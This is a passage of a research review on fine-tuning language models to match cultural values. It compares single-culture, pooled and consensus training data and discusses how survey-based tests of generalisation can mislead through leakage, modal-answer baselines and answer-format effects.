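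The tests also have little to do with values, since most of them involve classifying text as offensive, hateful or spam. GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it couldn't judge a sentence without context, while the fine-tuned models usually gave a definite answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving definite answers more often, rather than from learning about a culture. Scoring the German model on the Arabic tests would help to separate the two effects, but the main results only show how each single-culture model did on tests for its own culture.

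Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion with a method called CultureSPA, which gets its training answers from the model itself:

1. Starting from 260 WVS questions, the model writes about 13,000 new ones on the same 13 subjects.
2. It answers each question once with no country in the prompt, and once as a person from each of 18 countries.
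3. The developer keeps an answer for a country only if it differs from the answer the model gave with no country in the prompt. This left 62,127 examples.
4. The developer trains either one joint model on all the examples or a separate model for each country. The prompt names the country in both cases.

The team scored Llama 3 8B by how close its answers were to each country's most common answer, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Before training, the model's average score was 66.22.

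| Share of the data used | Separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66.19 | 65.52 |
| 40% | 65.75 | 66.47 |
| 60% | 66.23 | 66.56 |
| 80% | 66.44 | 66.63 |
| 100% | 66.75 | 67.29 |

Joint training did better than training on one culture at four of the five data sizes. Xu and colleagues think that examples from several cultures help a model learn how those cultures relate.

A simpler explanation is that the joint model had more data. It trained on 62,127 examples, while each separate model had about 3,450 on average if it learned only from its own country's share, as the method implies. With 20% of the data, the joint model still had about 12,400 examples, more than three times the average for the separate models at 100%, but it scored lower (65.52 against 66.75). So joint training usually scores higher when the models have equal data per country, but separate models score slightly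 higher in the closest available comparison by total data.

All of these differences are small. Three of the ten trained versions scored below the untrained model, and full joint training raised the average by only about one point. The lowest country score rose even less, from 60.09 for Kenya before training to 60.47 for Ethiopia afterwards, as Ethiopia's own score had fallen from 61.92. The joint model's mathematics score also fell slightly, from 79.3 to 77.9, while its general knowledge was unchanged.

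Both studies specified which culture their shared models should answer for. The results therefore show how well one model can switch between cultures, but not how it answers when no country is specified. Consensus training is mainly meant to improve those default answers.

*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts with and without cultural cues, though it measured preferences between things such as foods, drinks and names rather than value judgments. In a sentence about a typical Korean dessert drink, for example, a model should rate the rice drink sikhye above espresso. In a sentence about someone drinking alone at home, it should favour neither. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model rates a Western item above a local one, so the target is 0% with a cultural cue and 50% without one.

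Lee and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of ten language settings such as Korean, Hindi and Arabic. They then trained one joint adapter on the data from all ten. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | With a cultural cue (target 0) | Without a cue (target 50) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| Ten separate adapters | 15.2 | 50.3 |
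| One joint adapter | 17.2 | 56.2 |

With a cue, the joint adapter kept about 91% of the improvement (19.2 of 21.2 points). Without one, it overshot the target and favoured Western items. The team attributes part of the overshoot to the training settings, which had been adjusted for four of the separate adapters but not for the joint one. With the same default settings, the separate adapters averaged 53.5. The remaining 2.7 points could come from interference between cultures that share an adapter.

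As with CultureSPA, pooled training used the same amount of data per culture as training on one culture, but more in total. This time the extra data didn't prevent a loss on prompts without a cue, so pooling may not produce a neutral default.

The 91% figure may also overstate how well joint training works, because this task was unusually easy to share across cultures. The alternative to the local item was always Western. The team found that training the separate adapters had made Western items much less likely in sentences with a cue but had barely changed the likelihood of local items. The models had mostly learned to rule out Western items when the sentence pointed to another culture, which works the same way in Korean and Hindi. Greek and Indonesian opinions about casual sex don't share a rule like that.

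### What happens without the agreed preferences

Some researchers do the reverse of consensus training and remove the preferences that a country shares with everyone else, so that training focuses on the distinctive ones. Deepak and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, using PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbots' replies. They built reward models, which predict the reply a person will prefer, for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

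As a stand-in for worldwide opinion, the team used an existing reward model trained on broad preference data, which it calls the global model. For each country, it dropped the preference pairs on which the global model already agreed with the person, leaving between a third and a half of the data in the basic version. It then gave less weight to pairs on which the global model strongly disagreed:

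Weight = e^((score of preferred reply − score of other reply) / β), up to a maximum of 1

The scores come from the global model, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if the global model scores the rejected reply half a point higher than the chosen one, and 0.14 if the gap is two points. The reasoning is that a mild disagreement may be a real cultural difference, while a strong one is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme opinion.

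The table shows how often each version predicted people's choices, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only the choices that the global model got wrong.

| Training data | All choices | Choices the global model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (the global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only the pairs that disagree | 46.9% | 63.0% |
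| Only the pairs that disagree, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| The same, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The reward model trained without the agreed pairs, and without weighting, did worse than chance. Judging by the figures, it predicted only about 36% of the choices that the global model got right, compared with about 87% for the version trained on all the country's data. This makes sense, because every training example contradicted the model's existing preference. Oh and colleagues think that filtering alone may destabilise training. The result is mildly encouraging for consensus training, because it suggests that agreed preferences are useful even when a model already predicts them correctly.

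Weighting repaired the damage, but the full method beat ordinary training on a country's data by only 0.6 points, or 1.3 with tuned settings. As a control, which a consensus study would also need, the team discarded the same number of pairs at random. Accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 63.7% when they used the global model to choose which pairs to discard. Both versions used weighting, so the difference came from the choice of pairs.

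The advantage didn't carry over to Tülu 3, a larger reward model. Ordinary training on a country's data reached 62.9%, while the full method reached only 61.8% even with tuned settings, below the untouched global model's 62.6%. Weighting without filtering did best, at 63.0%, and filtering without weighting again did worst, at 39.1%.

The experiment has no pooled model for the seven countries, and "agreement" means agreement with a single global reward model. A Chilean and an Israeli could share a preference that this model gets wrong, and the filter would then classify it as distinctive to each country.

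In CultureSPA, Xu and colleagues compared three training sets of equal size, with less encouraging results. One contained answers that changed when the prompt named a country, another contained answers that stayed the same, and the third was a random selection. Training on the unchanged answers improved the match with a few countries, such as Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, but made it significantly worse for Asian and African countries. The random selection helped across different cultures, and the changed answers helped most.

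The team suspects that when the model gives the same answer for every country, that answer often reflects the model's own bias rather than a consensus. Llama 3's default answers were closest to those of some North American and European countries, so training on the unchanged answers reinforced that leaning. This suggests that a developer who lets a model decide what everyone agrees on could end up with something close to single-culture training. It isn't evidence against training on items that people in different countries do agree on.

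### Training on one culture and testing on another

If two cultures share most of their moral judgments, a model trained on either should do well in both. Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, tested this with equal amounts of data from two datasets. One was the everyday-morality part of ETHICS, with judgments from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. The other was JCommonsenseMorality, which follows the ETHICS procedure for short sentences but takes its judgments from Japanese-speaking workers from Japan.

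Jinnai machine-translated each dataset into the other's language, which gave four training sets of 14,000 examples. He used each set to train three Japanese language models with DPO, marking the correct verdict as preferred. This is how often the models then gave the Japanese workers' verdict on new examples:

| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese judgments, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
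| Japanese judgments, in English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| ETHICS judgments, in Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| ETHICS judgments, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

Japanese judgments worked better than ETHICS judgments for all three models, even when the Japanese judgments were in English and the ETHICS ones in Japanese. Jinnai concludes that cultural differences may be harder for a model to bridge than language differences. But with both datasets in Japanese, the advantage of the Japanese judgments was 29 points for CALM2 and less than 3 for Swallow.

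On the ETHICS test, the advantage of training on data from the test's own culture nearly disappeared. CALM2 scored 78.3% after training on ETHICS and 76.7% after training on the Japanese judgments in English. Swallow scored 66.1% after training on ETHICS and 78.8% after training on the Japanese judgments in Japanese. The third model, llm-jp, scored about 40% whatever its training data. That is below chance for a choice between two verdicts, so its scores are little evidence about the effect of culture.

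The two datasets probably share a large core of judgments, since training on Japanese data prepared two models so well for the ETHICS test. But the Japanese test evidently includes something that models don't learn from ETHICS. For example, the Japanese dataset labels the sentence "I'm addicted to gambling" as wrong, while GPT-3.5's response identified no moral error in it and warned about addiction and money problems. Jinnai acknowledges that other differences could have contributed to the result, including the translations and the websites used to recruit the workers.

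More general preference data also helped. Jinnai translated English requests to chatbots into Japanese, had CALM2 answer each one twice, and used a reward model trained mostly on English and Spanish messages to choose the better answer. Training on those choices raised CALM2's score on the Japanese test from 55.6% to 72.1%, nearly three quarters of the gain from training on Japanese moral judgments. CALM2's ETHICS score fell from 75.4% to 61.2%, possibly because the model became less fluent in English. CALM2 also became better at following instructions, so part of its gain on the Japanese test may reflect that rather than moral learning.

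Local data has a clearer advantage on questions about local life. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 3,490 questions on subjects such as social norms, proverbs and everyday customs. Native speakers from Chinese, Arab and Japanese cultures rated models' answers from 1 to 10. The team then used DPO to train four models on the best- and worst-rated answers. Every model's average rating rose in all three cultures. The gains ranged from 0.01 to 1.10 points and averaged about 0.4.

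Guo and colleagues report that the local data worked better than general preference datasets with 3 to 17 times as many examples, so the amount of data can't explain the result. But the general datasets were about qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their weaker performance therefore doesn't show that judgments different cultures agree on would also do worse.

The team also found that adding questions about foreign cultures improved models' answers about the local one, from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese culture and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture. This does not show that mixing values helps, because the experiment added new subjects but kept the same annotators. A Chinese annotator who rates an answer about German customs still applies a Chinese view of what a good answer is.

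*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, comes closest to filling in a single-culture row of the ideal comparison, because it trained on one country and tested on three. It compares models' answers with those of WVS respondents to the question "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers divided respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They asked each model to answer 100 times as a member of each group and measured the gap between its answers and the human ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

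They then fine-tuned two of the models on the five groups each had represented worst. These were all American for Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. They trained each model on its groups' most common answers to about 200 questions on subjects other than religion. The table gives each country's average gap before and after training, across groups both inside and outside the training data.

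| Respondents | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 → 0.250 | 0.436 → 0.520 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 → 0.217 | 0.286 → 0.285 |
| United States | 0.288 → 0.277 | 0.348 → 0.301 |

Bielik's gap shrank by about 17% for the five American groups in its training data. On average, it did not shrink for other Americans, while it shrank for Slovaks and grew sharply for Chinese respondents. Before training, the five groups with the largest gaps were all American. Afterwards, all five were groups of older Chinese people. Training raised Bielik's answers for everyone, even though each prompt named the person's country. This happened to bring the model closer to Slovaks, whose average answer of 6.4 is near the American 6.7, but moved it further from Chinese respondents, whose average is 2.8.

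Consensus or pooled training is supposed to avoid this kind of harm. The harm is not visible in the averages, because the change over all the groups outside the training data was small and not statistically significant.

Training Qwen on Chinese answers made it match Chinese respondents less well and Americans better, which contradicts the assumption that training on one culture at least improves the match with that culture. The researchers suggest that the model's small size may be a cause, and they suspect that its earlier safety training favours moderately religious answers. The study used only one test question, so it is hard to know whether either pattern is typical. It also did not include a model trained on groups from all three countries, which would have shown whether mixing prevents the damage.

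### How to add the missing consensus model

Researchers have tested joint training on pooled data, but none of these studies tested filtering for agreement between cultures. The Peking University team trained models on negotiated compromises but did not do a matching DPO run on one country's answers. These studies therefore don't show whether consensus data works better than single-culture data or pooled data of the same size.

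The existing results are mixed. Oh and colleagues found that a model performs worse when its training data contains no agreed preferences, and Jinnai found a good deal of transfer from Japanese to American judgments. But the advantage of local training on the Japanese test suggests that filtering for shared values would remove some of what local people care about, and CultureSPA's unchanged answers helped the countries that the model already matched best.

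Jinnai's materials would suit a first experiment because they already include two datasets of equal size and two tests. Japanese workers could label the ETHICS examples, American workers could label the Japanese ones, and the consensus model would learn from 14,000 examples on which both groups agree. But ETHICS had already excluded most disputed cases. If Japanese workers agreed with its labels about 94% of the time, as the Indian workers did, the filter would remove so little of ETHICS that the consensus and pooled models might be almost the same.

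WVS questions would give a sharper contrast because countries disagree about many of them, and the answers are already available. Training would also be quick. Fine-tuning Bielik on 1,180 examples took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor. With ten countries, the full comparison needs ten single-country models trained on all topics, ten more trained on the agreed items, a consensus model, a pooled model, and a model trained on a random subset of the pooled data the same size as the consensus data. At Bielik's pace, those 23 runs would take a little over five hours, and running each one three times to check for chance differences would take about 16.

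## Testing on survey questions and topics left out of training

A consensus dataset omits subjects that divide cultures, such as casual sex and abortion, so a model trained on it has to generalise from other subjects to answer questions about them. Researchers often report that a trained model generalises, but they use the word for four different tests. A model can pass the easier tests without learning anything that helps on a new subject.

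### Four tests of generalisation

Suppose a developer trains a model on the answers of 1,000 Greeks to the WVS question about violence against other people. The developer could then test the model in these ways:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| New respondents | Other Greeks answer the same question |
| New countries or subgroups | Indonesians answer the same question |
| New questions on a trained topic | Greeks say whether parents may beat their children |
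| New topics | Greeks say how much they trust the courts |

Testing on new respondents is the easiest test to pass, because two random samples of 1,000 people from one country rarely differ by more than four or five percentage points. A model that has memorised the Greek percentages will match any other large sample of Greeks. Testing on new countries is harder, but the model has already learned how people elsewhere answered the same question, and people in most countries give similar answers about violence. The most important test for consensus training is a new topic, where the model has no answers to copy.

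It isn't always clear whether a test question covers a new topic. The WVS, for example, asks separately about casual sex and sex before marriage. A developer could train a model on one question and test it on the other as a new topic, but the model could do well by giving much the same answer to both.

### How test answers leak into training

Leakage happens when information about the test answers reaches a model before the test. Near-duplicate questions are the most common cause, and holding out a later wave of the same survey doesn't prevent it. According to Liu and colleagues, the World Values Survey keeps most of its questions consistent from wave to wave, and returning countries reuse their earlier translations of repeated questions. A model trained on the seventh wave and tested on the eighth would therefore be tested mostly on repeated questions. That would show whether it can handle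 new respondents and changes of opinion over time, but not new topics.

Answers can also leak through the prompt. Many studies give the model a persona, a short description of the respondent it should imitate. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, the persona mentions how traditional the person's outlook is, based on an index calculated partly from the person's survey answers, including those to two of the six test questions. The prompt therefore hints at those two answers, one of which is about whether homosexuality is justifiable. Leaving out both questions did not change the study's overall pattern, but it is safer to build personas only from questions that are not in the test.

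The third route is pre-training, because survey organisations publish their results online, where developers collect text for language models. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from the website for a Pew Research Center survey they were using as a test. But when they had it generate the survey's scores, both the scores and the ranking of countries were wrong, so a model trained on a page of results has not necessarily memorised them.

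Leakage from pre-training matters less when comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, because both versions share the same pre-training data. But fine-tuning on survey questions could still make it easier for the model to use survey results it has memorised. A survey conducted after the model's pre-training data ends is a better test, as long as its questions are new too.

### The modal-answer baseline

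A model can also score well because the test is easy. The modal-answer baseline is the accuracy someone would reach by always giving the most common human answer to a question. Suppose 100 people in each of three countries say whether an action is justifiable:

| Country | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 10 |

Across the three countries, 180 of the 300 people say "never", so always predicting "never" is right 60% of the time. If training raises a model's accuracy from 40% to 61%, the model is only one point better than this rule, which ignores who is answering, despite the gain of 21 points. A stricter baseline predicts each country's own most common answer, which would be right for 80 people in A, 70 in B and 60 in C, or 70% of the total.

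The baseline always predicts the most common human answer to the test question. Because it needs those answers, it can be used to judge models but not to predict responses to a new question. On the six held-out questions in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, the best model reached 57.9% accuracy, against 52.6% for the baseline.

The baseline of always giving the most common answer scores highest on the questions that a consensus filter would keep. If 90% of Greeks say violence is never justifiable, that answer is right for 90% of them, and training can add little. A very high score on held-out agreed questions could therefore be poor evidence that training a consensus model worked.

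### An early test on 19 moral topics

Ramezani and Xu ran one of the earliest experiments on this question, comparing three ways of holding out data. They used answers from 55 countries on 19 moral topics in the WVS, such as divorce and political violence. They also used a 2013 Pew survey on eight moral topics, with about 100 people in each of 40 countries. For each country and topic, they averaged the answers into one rating between −1 (never justifiable or morally unacceptable) and 1 (always justifiable or morally acceptable).

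To get a model's rating, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "In Greece having casual sex is", and compared the probabilities of opposite endings, such as "right" and "wrong":

Score for one pair of endings = ln(p(positive ending) / p(negative ending))

The score is ln 2, or 0.69, if "right" is twice as likely as "wrong", and −0.69 if it is half as likely. The model's rating is the average score over five pairs of endings. Ramezani and Xu then correlated the model's ratings with the human ones.

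The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on pooled data from each survey, with the country named in every example. In the random split, they held out a fifth of the combinations of country and topic. The model might be trained on Greek views of divorce and Indonesian views of casual sex, then be tested on Greek views of casual sex. In the country-based split, they held out all data for 11 countries from the WVS and eight from Pew. In the topic-based split, they held out all data for four topics from the WVS and two from Pew.

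| Survey | What they held out | Correlation before training | Correlation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | Random combinations | 0.271 | 0.832 |
| WVS | Countries | 0.225 | 0.759 |
| WVS | Topics | 0.286 | 0.508 |
| Pew | Random combinations | 0.204 | 0.818 |
| Pew | Countries | 0.055 | 0.764 |
| Pew | Topics | −0.146 | 0.733 |

Training helped in every case, but on the World Values Survey it helped less than half as much with new topics (a gain of 0.22) as with new countries (a gain of 0.53).

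The high correlations for new countries are less impressive than they look, because some topics are much more widely condemned than others. Suppose the true ratings for violence are −0.9 in Greece and −0.8 in Indonesia, and those for casual sex are 0 and −0.8. A model that predicts each topic's average for both countries would answer −0.85 for violence and −0.4 for casual sex. Its predictions would correlate at 0.62 with the true ratings, even though it doesn't distinguish between the two countries. In the random and country-based splits, GPT-2 could learn these averages from the training data. Predicting them is the equivalent, for correlations, of the modal-answer baseline. Comparing the trained model only with GPT-2 before this training doesn't show how much of the gain comes from learning the averages.

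The 0.508 from the topic-based split is more informative because the model had no averages to learn, but related questions may have helped. The 19 topics include both casual sex and sex before marriage, as well as violence against other people, wife-beating and the beating of children. If Ramezani and Xu's random draw held out casual sex, there was an 83% chance that sex before marriage stayed in the training data. By the stricter definition, their topic-based split falls between a test of new questions and a test of new topics.

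The Pew result of 0.733 is harder to interpret because it depends on only two held-out topics. If people nearly everywhere condemn one and accept the other, a model will have a high correlation just by putting the two in the right order.

Ramezani and Xu also tested whether the models could identify which topics divide countries, which is close to what a consensus filter has to do. For each topic, they measured how much ratings varied between countries in the survey and in the model's output. On the WVS, the correlation between the two measures rose from 0.579 before training to 0.893 after training on the random split. But the training data in that split included every topic, so this result is not evidence that the model could identify disagreement about a new one.

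Their last test compared GPT-2 with English speakers' ratings of mostly uncontroversial judgments. Training on WVS lowered the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.71, and training on Pew lowered it more, to between 0.61 and 0.67. Few of these judgments appeared in the surveys, so this training mostly didn't cover them either. Pooled training thus improved the model's answers on held-out survey topics but worsened them on a different set of topics, where people mostly agree.

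The losses may be due to the narrow training data, since training on Pew's eight topics caused larger losses than training on the WVS's 19. They may also have occurred because every training sentence named a country, while the final test named none. The experiment used models of the GPT-2 generation, which complete sentences but were not trained to follow instructions, so the size of these effects may be quite different in current models.

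### Learning opinions from advertising

More recently, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, trained models on how Americans respond to advertisements instead of on survey questions, on the theory that people's behaviour reflects their opinions. Meta's public library of ads gives the age, gender and state of the people who saw each one. The team collected about 1.5 million ads, corrected the viewing figures for the size of each group, and turned them into 50 million training examples. In some, the model predicted which group an ad would appeal to most. In others, it wrote an ad for a given audience, adapted an ad for a different audience, or made an ad more persuasive.

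The theory has some support. People in regions that responded similarly to ads also tended to give similar answers in Pew surveys. The correlation was 0.87 for regions and 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender. But advertisers choose whom to target, so the figures partly reflect what they believe about these groups.

The team tested the models on 14,554 Pew questions covering 104 topics, only about 28% of which overlapped with the ads. It also tested them separately on surveys from March to August 2023, after the original models' pre-training data ended. The scores measure how closely a model's answers match those of the American public, and 100 is a perfect match.

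| Model | All Pew questions, before and after | 2023 surveys, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 83.61 → 85.15 | 82.97 → 84.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.93 → 85.16 | 83.65 → 84.89 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.18 → 85.76 | 82.97 → 84.72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 85.08 → 86.65 | 84.92 → 85.16 |

All four models improved on both tests, so the gains extended to new questions and, since most of the topics were absent from the ads, to new topics. The models also improved by 1.3 to 3.3 points on questions from surveys in other countries, although all the ads were aimed at Americans.

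But the gains are small, and a model may score high on this scale without any information about public opinion. Suh and colleagues found that giving every option the same probability leaves an error of 0.178 on a smaller set of Pew questions. If the two scales correspond, that method would score about 82 here, three to five points below the trained models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report scores above 91 for the 13B model on eight individual topics, including religion, but its overall average is 85.76.

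It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the information about audiences. Chat models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, and almost any further training might spread it across more answers. The team could test this by training a copy on the same ads with the audiences randomly reassigned. If that copy improved as much, the models would not have learned opinions from behaviour.

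The training data is closest to pooled data, since it combines the behaviour of many groups whether or not they agree. But all the groups live in one country, so the results provide little evidence about mixing data from different cultures.

### New subgroups in Singapore

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested whether models could predict the views of groups that were not named in training. They divided the WVS's 2,012 Singaporean respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They trained models on 50 subgroups, defined by one trait (such as Buddhists) or by sex and one other trait (such as Malay women). They then tested them on 48 other combinations, such as Chinese Buddhists or Hindus aged 35 to 44. The model had to give each subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions.

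The average accuracy of seven open models on the unseen subgroups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, but the gains varied widely. Sailor2, a model built for South-East Asian languages, went from 35.6% to 72.0%, while Phi-4-mini gained only 2.9 points. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% without any training on the survey.

The test covers only new subgroups, and it is a mild one, because the training and test sets share the same 214 questions and the same respondents. A Chinese Buddhist's answers, for example, had already counted towards the most common answer among Chinese respondents and among Buddhists. The models improved by almost the same amount on the training subgroups (18.7 points) as on the unseen ones, which would be expected if they had mainly learned the usual Singaporean answer to each question.

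A simple table of the most common national answer to each question, a version of the modal-answer baseline, might have done as well as the trained models. It would be right every time on 49 of the 214 questions, because every subgroup had the same most common answer to them. The study's main comparisons are with untrained models and OpenAI's models, so they don't show how much better the trained models do than the table.

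Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' pre-training data may have included the WVS results, but they doubt that this explains much. Predicting the views of a small subgroup is harder than recalling a national figure, and GPT-4.1's modest score suggests that it had not memorised the answers. Their argument is convincing for the untrained models' scores, but it doesn't address the more serious problem, which is the overlap between the training and test subgroups.

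The team also found that training narrowed the relative gap between the best and worst subgroups in accuracy, from 0.240 to 0.179, but widened it in the average distance between predicted and actual answers, from 0.280 to 0.336. The relative gap is the difference between the two subgroups' figures divided by the higher one.

The increase comes partly from dividing by a smaller number. Among subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 and the smallest from 0.232 to 0.145. The difference between them shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, but it grew from 26% to 33% of the largest error. Every subgroup improved, but those that improved most were often not those that had started furthest behind. Malays aged 55 to 64 had the largest error both before and after training, and their accuracy rose less than that of any other group in the comparison.

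### What could carry learning to a new topic

If a model improves on a topic left out of training, something it learned from the training topics must apply to the new one. It could have learned a general value dimension. For instance, people who accept divorce are more likely to accept abortion, so data on attitudes to one helps predict attitudes to the other.

The model could instead have learned a country's overall position, such as that Indonesians tend to be stricter than Greeks. This would help on many topics but mislead on others. Chinese respondents give God little importance on average, yet most of them rule out casual sex. A model that had learned to treat China as secular, and to predict permissive answers for secular countries, would badly underestimate how many Chinese respondents rule it out.

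A model's score on questions left out of training may improve simply because the model learned the answer format. Survey training teaches a chat model to spread its answers over the options, as a population does, and that improves its score on almost any question.

These explanations predict different results:

| What the model learned | Gain when the prompt names the wrong country | Gain after training on randomly shuffled answers | New topics that improve |
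|---|---|---|---|
| A general value dimension | Partly remains | Disappears | Those related to the training topics |
| A country's overall position | Disappears | Disappears | Those on which the country leans the same way |
| The answer format | Remains | Remains | Nearly all, by similar amounts |

Cao and colleagues ran the wrong-country test in their work on pooled WVS data. They trained on 150 questions in 46 countries and held out a separate block of questions, mostly about politics. They also held out all eight African countries. The table shows the results for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, where a score of 1 means a perfect match.

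| Test | Before training | After training | After training, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions in African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| New topics in the trained countries | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| New topics in African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |

On new topics in the trained countries, 89% of the gain remained when the prompt named a random country instead of the right one (0.171 of 0.192). Naming the right country added 0.021 on new topics, compared with 0.055 on familiar questions. Knowing a country's overall position can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement.

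Another comparison in the same study suggests that the gains on new topics came partly from learning the answer format. The version of Llama 3 without chat training already spread its answers more as people do, and training on the survey raised its score on new topics only from 0.749 to 0.770. The chat version gained nine times as much but ended up at almost the same level. It probably gained mostly by recovering the ability to spread its answers, which chat training had weakened. On trained questions in African countries, the version without chat training still gained 0.090, so it had also learned something about the questions themselves.

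*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) provides further evidence for the role of the answer format, using Llama 3.2 1B and American opinion surveys. Before training, the model's average error was 0.22. Jo reduced it to 0.17 just by adjusting the temperature, which spread the model's probability more evenly across the options without changing their ranking. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.13 on held-out questions, so roughly half of the improvement was possible without teaching the model anything about public opinion.

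The fine-tuned model also became less certain and less accurate on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that training on answer letters interfered with how the model used letters in other tests. This fits the idea that the model had learned to spread its answers across the options, which suits questions people disagree on but not those with only one correct answer.

Jo's main experiment also gives some support to value dimensions. He divided the survey questions into eight topics, trained a separate copy of the model on each one, and tested it on the others. Training improved results for nearly every pair of topics, as the answer-format explanation predicts, but the gains were largest between related topics. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with trust in institutions, and training on attitudes to AI and technology companies helped most with questions about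 online dating and social media. Learning the format alone would do little to explain this pattern, although questions on related topics may also have similar answer options.

Suh and colleagues found clearer signs that a model can learn about groups. They tested their models on Pew surveys outside the training data, including some on new topics, and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. On the Pew questions, their error was 32–46% lower than that of the best alternative method. They also tested prompts that named a different group. The trained model's predictions were only slightly off when that group had a similar level of education and further off when the level was very different, just as the real groups' answers differ more. The untrained model showed no such pattern. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72–78% of the improvement, which suggests that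 the model learned something simple quickly, perhaps the format, and the finer differences more slowly.

All three mechanisms therefore seem to play some part, but the answer format probably accounts for most of a chat model's gain on new topics. The missing control is a copy of the model trained on shuffled answers, with the same questions and human percentages paired at random across questions and countries. Any gain this copy made on new topics could not come from knowledge of anyone's values.

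### Consensus data and held-out topics together

None of these experiments trained a model on judgments that different countries agree on. Bakker and colleagues came closest to combining consensus training with tests on new topics, but their system drafted compromises from other people's opinions instead of taking a position of its own. The Peking University team's 2025 study of negotiated answers did not test on held-out topics.

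The evidence from pooled data may not carry over to consensus data, which contains hardly any differences between countries and so can't teach a model a country's overall position. The model could still learn the answer format and general value dimensions, and both could cause problems. On the WVS's questions about what is justifiable, the agreed items are mostly acts that people condemn, such as violence and theft. A model trained on them might learn to answer "never" to any question of this form. It would then also condemn casual sex and divorce, and a developer could mistake this for a conservative value that the model had learned from the data. Including agreed judgments in favour of something, or reversing the scale in half of the examples, would help to prevent this.

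A direct test could reuse Cao and colleagues' blocks of questions. The developer would train one copy of a model on items that cultures agree on, a second on pooled data of the same size, and a third on shuffled answers. It would then test all three on topics outside the training block, using prompts that don't name a country. Related questions would have to stay on the same side of the split, so if a question about casual sex was in the test, one about sex before marriage could not be in the training data.

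The developer would also have to decide what counts as a good answer when countries disagree. In Greece 18% of respondents say casual sex is never justifiable, and in Indonesia 82% do. If a model gives that answer 90% of the time, it is 72 points from the Greek figure and eight from the Indonesian one. If training lowers the model's rate to 50%, it will be 32 points from both. That cuts the largest distance from 72 points to 32 but the average only from 40 to 32, and it leaves the model further from the Indonesian figure than before.

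## Testing on open-ended advice and dilemmas

Better survey answers don't guarantee better advice. Suppose a senior job opens up at a Japanese user's company, and applying would mean competing with several colleagues. A model that gives typical Japanese answers to survey questions about competition may still tell the user to apply and be confident.

One reason to test on open-ended advice and dilemmas is that survey training mainly changes the probabilities of a few answer letters or numbers, while advice runs to hundreds of tokens. Another is that a survey question usually isolates one value, while a dilemma puts several in conflict. Someone can rate both ambition and harmony as important without having decided which should give way when a colleague wants the same job.

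A test of advice needs prompts that don't resemble the training questions. It also needs to score answers with a different value framework from the one used in training, since a model might otherwise do well by repeating that framework's categories. People from the culture concerned should judge the advice, because a model judge may make the same mistakes about that culture as the model it is scoring.

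### Survey answers rewritten as advice

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting all three requirements. It starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the latest complete wave of the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. *PLURAL* keeps the 41 of the survey's 59 groups of related questions that concern how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. It drops questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services.

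The team then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For every person and question group, it produced training data in two stages:

1. A language model receives the person's demographic details, the questions and the person's answers. It writes five triplets, each made up of a request for advice, a response the person would prefer and a response they would like less.
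2. A language model expands both responses into full answers of the kind a chatbot gives, keeping the position the same.

In one triplet, a factory worker's colleagues are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against joining and suggests reporting the danger through official channels. A respondent with different views on strikes could lead to the opposite preference.

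Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 triplets, although 20 countries with 100 people each, 41 question groups per person and five triplets per group would give 410,000. They checked 50 triplets by hand and found 98% faithful to the survey answers. Occasional errors included a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. A simple program identified which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using the triplets, compared with 89% using the original survey answers and 20% by chance, so the rewriting kept most of the differences between countries.

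### Results on 900 dilemmas

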